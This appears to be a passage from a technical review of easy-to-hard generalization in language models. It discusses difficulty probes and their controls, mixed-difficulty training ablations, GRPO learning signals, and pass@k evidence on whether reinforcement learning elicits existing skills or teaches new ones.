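Activations also contain information about difficulty itself. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict the scores in Easy2Hard-Bench. The best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty on competition mathematics, where the scores come from human results, but only 0.58 on GSM8K, where they come from language models. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) avoided this confound by predicting both kinds of difficulty from the same activations. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate, and in both cases activations predicted difficulty better than the problem's length or vocabulary did.

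A difficulty signal matters for transfer because a model can't learn a habit specific to one tier unless it can distinguish the tiers. Training on easy questions could teach the model a habit that it uses only when its activations mark a question as easy, leaving its behaviour on hard questions unchanged. If this happened often, we would expect worse transfer between human tiers than between model-based ones, since models represent human difficulty more clearly. Published results lean the other way. Kordi and colleagues found less transfer between model-based tiers, though their experiments differed in many other respects. The signal makes tier-specific habits possible, but it is weak evidence that training produces them.

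Lugoloobi and Russell also shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the difficulty direction while it solved MATH-500 problems. Shifting toward "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, and the model wrote shorter replies with more code. In their example, the unshifted model repeated one word until it ran out of space, so some of the gain probably came from preventing such breakdowns. They tried this on only one model.

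Training can change the directions that probes detect. During one reinforcement learning run, Lugoloobi and Russell's probes for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, but their probes for GSM8K difficulty lost up to half their performance in some layers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred better between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods in base models than in chat models. A probe fitted before easy training may therefore fail afterward because the feature's direction has changed. Researchers should fit new probes to the trained model and run the cross-tier test both before and after training.

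### Controls for a probe

A probe with 16,384 weights can fit almost any answers to 160 questions, so it should be judged only by its accuracy on new questions. Even that accuracy can be misleading if the new questions repeat something from the training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorizing. They trained probes on an older language model, ELMo, to identify words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorizing them word by word.

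A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores selectivity, which is 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. The hidden-layer probe's score on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about the model, although low selectivity doesn't mean the feature is absent.

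For tests of truth, researchers could give each city a random label and use different sentences about the same cities for training and testing. A probe that predicts the test labels has memorized the cities. As a separate check, they could train a probe on shuffled labels. It should score at chance on new questions, and a much higher score would mean the data is flawed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best possible solution to one is a lookup table, which makes them quite unlike real language tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the activations came from a randomly initialized model. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is safer for comparing two probes on one tier than for comparing two tiers.

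Length is the most obvious confound between tiers. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule it out as a reason for the failures, because their harder statements are longer. Adding irrelevant words to the two-city statements would help separate length from counting. The mix of answers also needs to match across tiers. Mallen and colleagues asked whether cities had more than 30,000 people and counted large cities as easy. The answer to every easy question was "yes", so no probe could learn to distinguish true from false on that tier, and they left the dataset out of this comparison. Wording also affects the results. With Mistral 7B, the best method's recovery ranged from 65% to 87%, depending on the prompt style used for fine-tuning and testing.

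*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) combined several of these checks when predicting the difficulty of planning problems from activations. It shuffled the difficulty scores, tested each probe on a task type missing from its training data, and removed everything in the activations that a linear formula could predict from surface features of the problem. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that its probe still predicted difficulty after controlling for prompt length and topic. The equivalent checks for a cross-tier test of correctness would be holding out whole subjects and comparing the probe with one that receives only question length, option length and word overlap. If the simpler probe transfers equally well, the activations add nothing to the prediction beyond those surface features.

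### Information that the model does not use

A probe that passes every control still shows only that information is present. The quirky models are a clear example. On hard questions in Bob's prompts, a probe trained with the correct answers scored about 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's prompts. The truth was equally easy to extract whether the model went on to give the right answer or the wrong one. (The model may still need the truth as an intermediate step, since Bob's version of a sum depends on the real sum.)

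Researchers can test whether a feature affects a model's answer by changing the feature and checking whether the answer changes. Marks and Tegmark gave the model false statements, added the truth direction to its activations, and measured how far the model moved toward answering "true". For true statements, they subtracted the direction and measured movement toward "false". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "true" as confidently as it does true ones, or vice versa. The table shows results for Llama 2 13B on statements about Spanish words.

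| Training data for the probe | How the weights were found | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| City locations | Difference in averages | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| City locations and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City locations and their negations | Difference in averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

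Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference in averages did, but the directions it found had much less effect on the model's answers. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the direction it found, at least at this size. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the directions from the two methods had similar effects when the training data was city locations.

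In the last row, the direction for likely text changed the answers considerably, although probes trained on likely text were poor at classifying truth overall. True statements about Spanish words also tend to be likely text, so shifting the model's activations along one direction may also shift them along the other. A large effect therefore shows that a direction influences the answer, but not what it represents.

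In the invented case, the researcher could test easy-to-hard transfer by finding a direction in the activations on easy questions, then removing it from the activations of both the untrained and the trained model on hard questions. If this eliminated the 12-point gain on hard questions, but removing a random direction did not, the gain would depend on a feature that easy questions share. Removing the direction might also damage the model generally, so the researcher should check that the model can still do something unrelated, such as continue ordinary text.

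### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Even if a model uses the same direction for easy and hard problems, it may not solve them by the same method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or many narrow rules. It matches individual neurons to the rules they appear to follow. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05". The paper classifies it under two rules, one for results with the digits 005 and the other for results from 4 to 6.

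Simple rules like these can combine to give an exact answer. To add 37 and 15, one neuron might promote results between 50 and 60, and another might promote results ending in 2. Neither neuron computes the sum, but 52 is the only number that both promote.

Such a collection of rules would carry over to harder sums only in part. Strengthening a rule about last digits on small sums should help with large ones, because the rule works for numbers of any size, but strengthening a rule for results between 50 and 60 would not help with a sum in the 700s. Gains would then shrink gradually as the problems became less alike, even if no single skill produced them. Kordi and colleagues found this sort of decline, though their clearest example was the expert questions of MMLU-Pro, not arithmetic.

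A probe could also transfer perfectly between difficulty tiers even if the model uses narrow rules. One part of the network could use different rules to answer small and large sums, while a later layer represents "this result is correct" in the same way for both. A successful cross-tier probe would detect that shared representation but not the difference in rules. The shared representation would be enough for the explanation that Hase and colleagues favour, as long as the model already computes the hard answers, but it would not show that practice on small sums improves the calculation of large ones.

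To compare the calculations themselves, a researcher could identify the neurons that matter most for small sums, disable them, and test the model on both small and large sums. If accuracy fell sharply on both, and disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect, small and large sums would share much of the calculation. If accuracy fell only on small sums, the model would be using different rules for each, even if a probe trained on one worked well on the other.

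## Mixing difficulty levels in the training data

A mixed-difficulty ablation is a set of training runs that add, remove or re-weight difficulty tiers in the data while everything else stays fixed. It can show whether easy and hard questions teach a model the same thing. Training one model on easy questions and another on hard ones can't show this, because both could gain a dozen points whether they learned the same thing or different things.

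### The design

In the invented example, the budget is 1,000 training questions. A model scores 52% on the hard tier after training on only easy questions and 54% after training on only hard ones. The ablation adds two training sets, one with 500 hard questions and one with 500 hard and 500 easy questions, and tests every model on both tiers. Suppose training on the 500 hard questions alone gives 53% on the hard tier. Doubling the hard questions to 1,000 then adds only one point, and the mixture's score should be compared with 53% as well as 54%.

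If the mixture also scores 53%, the easy half was redundant. Elicitation and format learning both predict this result, because 500 hard questions may be enough to draw out a skill or teach a layout.

A score of 56% would mean that the tiers teach different things that combine. More practice of the same kind can't explain it, since training on 1,000 hard questions reaches only 54%. Learning the format can't explain it either, if both tiers use the same one. Suppose, as in the simplified model, that a hard question has an easy step and an extra step. Training on the 500 hard questions might give 85% accuracy on the easy step and 62% on the extra step, and so 53% on hard questions. If adding the easy questions then raises accuracy on the easy step to 91%, accuracy on hard questions rises to 56%.

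A score of 51% could mean that the easy half interferes, perhaps through a tier-specific shortcut or forgetting, or just that the mixture had less practice on hard questions. If every run makes 1,000 updates with one question each, the half-budget arm trains on each hard question twice and the mixture only once. Training on each hard question equally often in both arms would rule out the second explanation, though the mixed run would then take longer.

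These differences are small. On a 600-question test, 3 points is 18 questions. If only one of the two models is right on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points, so one run per arm isn't enough to distinguish 53% from 56%. A test of 2,400 questions would halve the margin, and several training runs per arm would show how much the scores vary by chance.

With three or more tiers, a researcher can also leave out one tier at a time and replace it with questions from the others. If removing the medium tier lowers only the medium scores, those questions taught something specific to their own tier. If it lowers the hard scores too, the medium questions were helping the model carry over what it learned from easy questions to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues say their study doesn't cover mixtures of tiers.

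### Fine-tuning on easy, hard and all levels

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran part of this design on MATH in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They called levels 1 to 3 easy and levels 4 and 5 hard. They then fine-tuned Llemma, a mathematics model, on easy problems, hard problems or both, using two sets of model-written solutions, PRM800K (written by a version of GPT-4) and MetaMath (written by ChatGPT). The table gives the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model.

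| Fine-tuned on | PRM800K: all levels | PRM800K: hard | MetaMath: all levels | MetaMath: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard | 20.6% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Easy only | 19.8% | 12.2% | 30.0% | 14.9% |
| Hard only | 18.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 15.3% |

With both sets of solutions, the model trained on everything did worst on hard problems. This resembles the 51% outcome, in which the easy half interferes. But the percentages fit a hard tier of 262 problems, so with PRM800K the three models would have solved 26, 32 and 34 of them, and a gap of eight problems could easily be chance. The ordering is the same with MetaMath, but this adds only a little support because the base model and the test problems are the same. The training budget also varied, because the full training set contains both of the others, so the model trained on it saw more problems and made more updates.

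In their main result, Sun and colleagues compare training on only easy problems with training on all five difficulty levels. With PRM800K, easy-only training came within a point of full training at both 7 and 34 billion parameters. With MetaMath, it fell short by 1.4 points in the smaller model and 3.2 in the larger. They suggest that the PRM800K solutions are of lower quality and may have taught only the format of the task, while the MetaMath solutions also taught how to solve it. If so, the smaller gap with PRM800K would be a warning sign rather than a success, because easy problems can teach a format as well as hard ones can.

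The smaller model's results by difficulty tier don't fit this well. The easy-trained version did slightly better than the fully trained one on hard problems, so its whole shortfall came from the easy ones. With PRM800K, it solved 67 of the 238 easy problems, compared with 77 after full training. Adding hard problems to the training set seems to have helped with easy problems but not with hard ones. Sun and colleagues attribute the better overall score to a wider variety of problems.

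They also fine-tuned two sizes of Code Llama on programming problems, using either the introductory tier alone or all three tiers. On the hardest tier, the smaller model scored 12.2% when trained on all three tiers and 9.5% when trained on the introductory tier alone. The larger model scored 11.3% and 8.5%, respectively. These figures use the more lenient of two scoring methods. Under the strict one, the difference between the training sets was one or two problems out of 100.

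### Solving the hard question and missing the easy one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, varied the mixture under a fixed budget. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, changed the share with many steps, and repeated each run three times. They measured consistency, the chance that a model answers an easy question correctly given that it has answered a harder version correctly. If P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are its success rates on the easy and hard questions in pair i, then

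consistency = Σ P(aᵢ)P(bᵢ) / Σ P(bᵢ)

Each hard question contains the easy question it is paired with. In one pair, the easy question is how many bedrooms two houses have, and the hard question is how many windows those bedrooms have. Because of this, a failure to carry over from hard questions to easy ones is informative.

Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but it was highest with a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems, not with hard problems alone. The mixture's advantage doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy on hard questions, because consistency also rises when a model gets better at easy ones.

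Consistency varied widely among existing models. On mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8%, while Llama 2 7B scored 57.9%. The lower score could reflect unreliable answers rather than a lack of the skills needed for the parts of the problems the model solved. For example, a model that has a 60% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 50% chance for each hard one has a consistency of only 60%, even though it is always better at the easy version.

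Stronger evidence against a shared skill comes from pairs of questions in which a model succeeds more often on the hard one than on the easy one. Yang and colleagues found such pairs even for GPT-4. In one, the easy question included information that the answer didn't need, and GPT-4 used it after already reaching the right result. In others, it misread the question, used the wrong number or miscounted days. The unnecessary extra step looks like a habit suited to longer problems, which would make it a difficulty-specific shortcut, but the other errors look more like ordinary slips.

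### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

Fine-tuning can teach a model a solution that it would never have found, but in reinforcement learning the model must find the answer itself at least occasionally. Many recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question and compares them with one another. In its simplest form, the signal from attempt i is

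Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the group),

where rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every Aᵢ is zero and the question teaches nothing. For a model with success rate p and groups of G attempts, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. With five attempts, this works out as follows:

| Success rate on the question | Groups that provide a signal |
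|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% |

So a question can be too hard or too easy to learn from, whatever skill it requires. A model trained only on hard questions may gain nothing because it never received a reward, and one trained only on easy questions may gain nothing because its scores were nearly perfect at the start.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied the case where training problems are too hard, using a small Qwen2.5 model. The model received a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, in which several branches run outward from a centre. It had to write the path from the centre to the tip of one branch. In the hardest version, the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each.

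The model never solved the hardest version when it was trained on that version alone. Three algorithms that were more elaborate and designed to help when rewards are rare also failed. Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the ordinary algorithm and changed the training data.

| Training graphs (branches × nodes per branch) | Result on 10 × 10 graphs |
|---|---|
| 10 × 10 only | No success |
| 5 × 5 only | About 65% |
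| 5 × 5 and 10 × 10 | About 85% |
| 2 × 5 and 10 × 10 | Not solved |
| 5 × 2 and 10 × 10 | Not solved |
| All four kinds | Solved |

Training only on easy graphs took the model from zero to about 65% on hard graphs, while training on the hard graphs themselves produced no improvement. SGR is undefined here because the gain from hard training is zero, but the result is still one of the clearest cases of easy-to-hard transfer in the literature. Hard graphs became useful for training only once the model could solve some of them, which it learned to do by training on easier ones.

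The two failed mixtures come close to testing the effect of learning the format alone. They used the same kind of graph and answer as the successful mixture, and the model learned to solve their easier half. If the answer format had been the obstacle, either mixture should have removed it. The model must have learned something from the 5 × 5 graphs that it didn't learn from the smaller ones, such as the habit of following a branch to its end, backtracking and trying the next.

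The model's replies showed that it had learned shortcuts specific to each tier of smaller graphs. After training with two-branch graphs, it often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which works when there are only two. After training with two-node branches, it looked up the answer in the list of connections and never backtracked. The two-branch habit can't be the whole problem, though, because a model that correctly traced two branches out of ten would find the right one about 20% of the time, which would have been enough to start learning. The model must also have made mistakes on the longer branches.

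The failed runs might have succeeded with more training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical study, models a mixture in which each level's problems are R times as long as those of the level below. When R is small, the model progresses smoothly from each level to the next. When R is large, it masters the short problems, stalls for a long time and then improves abruptly. Prakash and Buvanesh stopped each run after 24 hours or 1,000 iterations, so a long stall and a permanent failure would have looked the same. They also did not test a mixture of every kind of graph except 5 × 5, which would have been the most informative comparison. If that mixture failed, the 5 × 5 graphs would be necessary as well as sufficient.

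### Training on the hardest tenth

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They sorted training problems by the model's success rate over five or ten attempts, then trained with GRPO on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a middle tenth or a random tenth. Every run had the same number of problems, attempts and updates. The table shows the gain in points on the ordinary GSM8K test set, which mixes difficulties.

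| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest tenth gave the best results for every model. The random tenth, which mixed difficulties, was only 1 to 5 points behind. The easiest tenth was far behind for three models but only 4 points behind for Llama, which started with a much lower score.

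The share of updates with any learning signal explains most of this pattern. For Qwen3 4B, the easiest problems provided a signal in 3.7% of updates and the hardest in 34.1%. For Llama, which still failed some of its easiest problems, the figures were 20.9% and 55.2%. The poor results from easy training are therefore weak evidence against a shared skill, because Qwen3 4B was already solving the easy problems and got little learning signal from them.

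"Hardest" is also relative. These were school word problems, and a model that fails five attempts at one may still be able to solve it. With a 10% success rate, it would fail all five 59% of the time. Pikus and colleagues picked the hardest problems in a set that their models could nearly master, while Prakash and Buvanesh used a task with no successes. The two results are compatible if difficulty is measured by starting success rate.

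A second experiment removed the easier problems from the training data. Pikus and colleagues took 1,000 GSM8K problems and separated those that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. For Phi-4, training on these 343 problems gave 92%, compared with 85% for all 1,000. The lower score may reflect wasted updates rather than interference from the easier problems. Each run lasted 1,000 updates with one problem per update, so the smaller set was repeated about three times. The full set was used only once, and two thirds of its updates went to problems the model could often solve already. Wasted updates are also the mundane explanation for the 51% score in the invented case.

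Part of the gain from hard problems could also come from learning format. Qwen3 4B's answers were marked correct less than a quarter of the time on 409 of the 1,000 problems, a surprisingly high share for school arithmetic. If the marking program missed some right answers, or if replies ran out of space, those problems would count as hard, and training on them would teach the model to finish its replies properly. Training on the easiest problems would not have this effect, because the model's replies to them were already passing. The study has no format-only arm to test this.

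Two other results are weaker than they look because they rest on few problems. On a task that involves tracking shuffled objects, training on the hardest tenth of the problems again worked best, but that tenth contains only 12 problems. Pikus and colleagues also report that only training on hard problems improved Qwen3 4B on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 33.3% to 40%, a difference of one problem on a 15-problem test.

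### When hard-only reinforcement learning does harm

Sun and colleagues also trained Llemma with reinforcement learning, and here hard-only training did worse than easy-only training on both tiers. They started from the model already fine-tuned on easy PRM800K solutions and rewarded correct final answers. The table covers two algorithms. PPO updates the model continually as it samples attempts, while ReST collects a batch of successful attempts and fine-tunes on them. (Their reward models, which judge solutions to hard problems, are a separate method.)

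| Problems used | PPO: easy test | PPO: hard test | ReST: easy test | ReST: hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.2% | 12.2% | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Easy | 42.0% | 14.1% | 33.2% | 12.6% |
| Hard | 34.0% | 9.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Easy and hard | 42.0% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 8.8% |

With PPO, training on hard problems raised accuracy on easy ones by about 6 points and lowered it on hard ones by 3. The gain on easy problems means the two tiers can't be entirely separate, but it doesn't explain why training on hard problems made the model worse at them.

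A shortage of successes would explain a small gain, but not a loss. The loss could plausibly be chance, since a drop from 12.2% to 9.2% is eight problems out of 262. But the paper has five pairs of runs that differ only in whether the training data included hard problems and their answers, and including them lowered the hard score every time. These pairs include tests of a third algorithm and a second starting model. They share test problems and starting models, so they are far from independent, but a drop in all five is hard to dismiss as chance.

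Lucky answers might be responsible. Suppose the model reaches the right answer through sound reasoning in 40% of attempts at easy problems and 8% of attempts at hard ones, and through bad reasoning in another 4% of each. Bad reasoning then makes up 9% of the rewarded attempts on easy problems and 33% on hard ones, so training on hard problems would reinforce much more of it. Reading a sample of the rewarded solutions could test this. Fine-tuning avoids the problem if the supplied solutions are sound. This fits the earlier table, where hard-only fine-tuning had the best score on hard problems with both sets of solutions.

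Differences in training method, starting success rate and reward explain most of the disagreement about hard training data. Hard problems are useful at any success rate when the model trains on correct solutions. When it trains on rewards alone, they are best if it already solves some of them, possibly harmful if many of its successes are lucky, and useless if it solves none. If training only on hard problems fails, a researcher should check the success rate and the rewarded replies before concluding anything about shared skills.

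### Mixture experiments from 2026

*Too Correct to Learn* (2026) describes the too-easy case in a newer model, Qwen3 4B, which reached 26.6% on AIME 2025 after reinforcement learning on MATH and 54.1% after training on DAPO-17K, a large collection of much harder problems. The collections differ in more than difficulty, so the whole gap can't be attributed to difficulty. The paper also reports a 15.1% gain on AIME 2025 from MATH problems when the training method forces the model to explore more varied solutions. This suggests that the model could still learn from the easy problems and that part of the shortfall came from the algorithm.

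*Learning from Less* (2026) compared easy-only and mixed training on small generated tasks. On counting questions, models trained only on easy examples did well on easy questions but failed on harder ones, while models trained on a mix did well across difficulty levels. The easy-only result resembles a shortcut that works only on easy questions. On graph questions, both groups of models failed beyond the easy level. The paper attributes that failure largely to the limit on reply length, since the problems needed long answers. A model that runs out of space will fail whether or not it has the skill, so researchers should count the truncated replies at each difficulty level before comparing the two kinds of training.

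In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough ablation of this group. They trained a very small model (107 million parameters) from scratch on generated stories about people, their relatives and the objects they exchange. Harder problems had a longer chain of relevant events or more distracting events. Pretraining covered short chains with few distractions. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 15 mixtures of 220,000 tasks each and tested the resulting models on 60 combinations of chain length and distraction.

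On problems that require following events forward, mixtures that covered both kinds of difficulty generally beat those that covered only one on the same budget. This corresponds to the 56% outcome, where the tiers teach different things that combine. Gains on combinations missing from the training data were about 50% to 70% as large as gains on those included. Zhu's group measured gains by whether at least one of 128 attempts got both the steps and the answer right. Learning the format is unlikely to explain the gains, since the model had already seen 3.2 million stories from the same generator in pretraining.

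When the model had to work backward to a missing event, however, its average accuracy on combinations missing from the training data fell below its level before reinforcement learning. The drop was statistically significant for six of the ten mixtures tested. Zhu and colleagues think that distracting events are especially harmful when a model has to reconstruct earlier states. The same model, trained in the same run, thus carried one kind of reasoning across difficulty levels but not another, so there may be no single answer to whether easy training transfers, even for one model and one dataset. A model this small may behave differently from the ones people use, although the researchers found that larger existing models were also worse at the backward problems.

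The order of training also matters. With the total budget fixed, shuffling all the tiers together worked better than moving from easy to hard in three stages, and three stages worked better than six. Zhu and colleagues suggest that each new stage overwrites part of what the model learned in the previous one. An ablation should therefore shuffle its tiers, because otherwise forgetting between stages could be mistaken for interference between easy and hard questions.

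Shuffling easy and hard questions together doesn't remove differences in subject between them. *DeReason* (2026) examined WebInstruct-Verified, a broad set of training questions that language models had rated for difficulty from 1 to 5. The easiest questions were spread fairly evenly over subjects such as history, biology and business, while mathematics dominated the two highest levels. A half-easy, half-hard mixture from this set would therefore also mix general knowledge with mathematics. If it scored 56% in the invented case, the extra points could come from combining subjects rather than difficulty levels. The researcher could test this by building the same mixture from mathematics questions alone.

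## Testing whether the skill was already in the model

After ruling out format, a researcher still has to find out whether easy training drew on a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. In the invented case, suppose the format-only arm reproduces two of the 12 points gained on hard questions, leaving ten to explain. A good first test is to give the untrained model many attempts at each hard question. If it already has the skill but uses it unreliably, some attempts should succeed.

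### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers sample a larger number, n, count the correct answers, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in 20 attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 19/20, or 5%. Half of all possible sets of ten attempts include the correct one, so pass@10 is 50%. A test's overall score is the average over its questions. (Treating 5% as the true success rate and calculating 1 − 0.95^10 would give only 40%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the formula above has no such bias.)

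Suppose the untrained model in the invented case scores 40% on hard questions with one attempt and 75% with 64, while the easy-trained model scores 52% with one attempt and also 75% with 64. Training has then made right answers more frequent on questions the model could already sometimes solve, as elicitation predicts. If the trained model instead reached 85% with 64 attempts, it would be solving some questions that the untrained model did not solve in 64 attempts, which favours teaching. Comparing the two models question by question is also useful, because averages can hide some questions becoming solvable while others stop being so.

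### Where pass@k misleads

On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%, because all ten guesses miss only about 6% of the time. With enough attempts, even this model will get almost every question right, so pass@k is nearly useless for multiple-choice tests like ARC and MMLU unless the researcher removes the options and asks for a written answer.

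Written answers can also be right for the wrong reasons. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled a small Qwen model 2,048 times on problems from the AIME 2024 competition. One problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, given how many own each item and how many own exactly two or three. In one solution, the model eventually found the right formula, but it added up the owners to 1,924 instead of 2,024, and then added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both sums were 100 too low, so the errors cancelled when it subtracted one from the other, and it reached the correct answer, 73. Yue and colleagues print this solution as an example of correct reasoning. The model did have the right method, but a strict checker would reject the solution.

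Repeated failure is also ambiguous, because a model with a 2.3% chance of solving a question on each attempt has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 128 attempts in a row. Multiplying the odds of a right answer by 20, as in the earlier reweighting example, would raise the model's chance on each attempt to 32% without adding any new ability.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of the debate over whether training draws out existing skills or adds new ones concerns reinforcement learning with answers checked by a program. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Their language models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and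 mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

The clearest figures come from their own training runs, in which they trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The table gives the model's scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
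|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the model's success rate on new olympiad problems had more than doubled, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts had hardly changed. After 450 steps, it could solve about 43 fewer problems within the same number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model find its existing solutions more efficiently but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

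The evidence for efficiency is stronger than the evidence for narrowing. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms. On Omni-MATH, with 256 attempts per problem, all six trained models scored within about two points of the untrained model, and three matched or slightly exceeded it. Longer training seems to cause the narrowing, at least in this model.

A comparison of individual problems supports the same conclusion. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model had solved all but one of those. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming result, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

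Pass@k can detect new abilities when training adds them. Yue and colleagues also tested a Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions written by a much stronger model. Its pass@k score stayed well above the original model's at every number of attempts. So training on another model's solutions can teach a model reasoning that it would rarely or never have produced on its own.

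### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives untrained models credit for flawed reasoning. They changed c in the formula to count only right answers with sound reasoning. Checking so many solutions by hand was impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times.

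Under ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with the version trained by reinforcement learning, as in the earlier study. When only sound solutions counted, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is particularly useful because Qwen2.5-32B's training data predates the competition, so the model can't have memorized the answers. The advantage was much less apparent on two easier tests and absent on Minerva, which includes physics and answers in forms that the training problems didn't use.

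Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read their 7-billion-parameter model's successful solutions to the hardest problems it could solve, which it got right less than 5% of the time. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and five of six AIME problems, excluding a seventh AIME problem they considered unclear. The trained model did no better, with sound solutions to four of six AIME problems. These checks cover few problems and a different model, but people read the solutions. Neither human reading nor automatic judging is conclusive, because people can miss mistakes, as the cancelling errors show, and an automatic judge might favour the careful style that reinforcement learning encourages.

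Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Attempts with sound reasoning then tend to earn more than the group's average reward, so training makes them more likely. This works only if some attempts already contain sound reasoning, so it explains how training strengthens a skill but not how the skill first appears.

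The gap at 1,024 attempts shows that training brought some solutions within practical reach, but it doesn't prove that the untrained model lacked the reasoning. A model that produces a sound solution once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of producing one within 1,024. According to Wen and colleagues, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) also reported gains at up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting one on programming problems, where guessing is unlikely to work. Reinforcement learning can therefore sometimes extend what a model solves within a realistic number of attempts, though it hasn't done so for many public models.

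### Practising single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for new abilities. They trained models only on single steps and tested them on chains of two to five. This directly tests easy-to-hard transfer, because the hard questions are built entirely from easy ones.

They invented four small symbolic systems, including one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube and another in which coded instructions move a traveller forward or back along a line. In the traveller system, "FWD (ad)" means 3 steps forward and "BACK (ef)" means 33 steps back, because the letters stand for digits in base 7. Combining them gives 30 steps back, or "BACK (ec)". Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families trained on 12,800 single-step problems for 100 updates. The test had 800 longer problems.

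Wang and colleagues selected the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. The training set contained no chains, so the models can't have memorized solutions to them.

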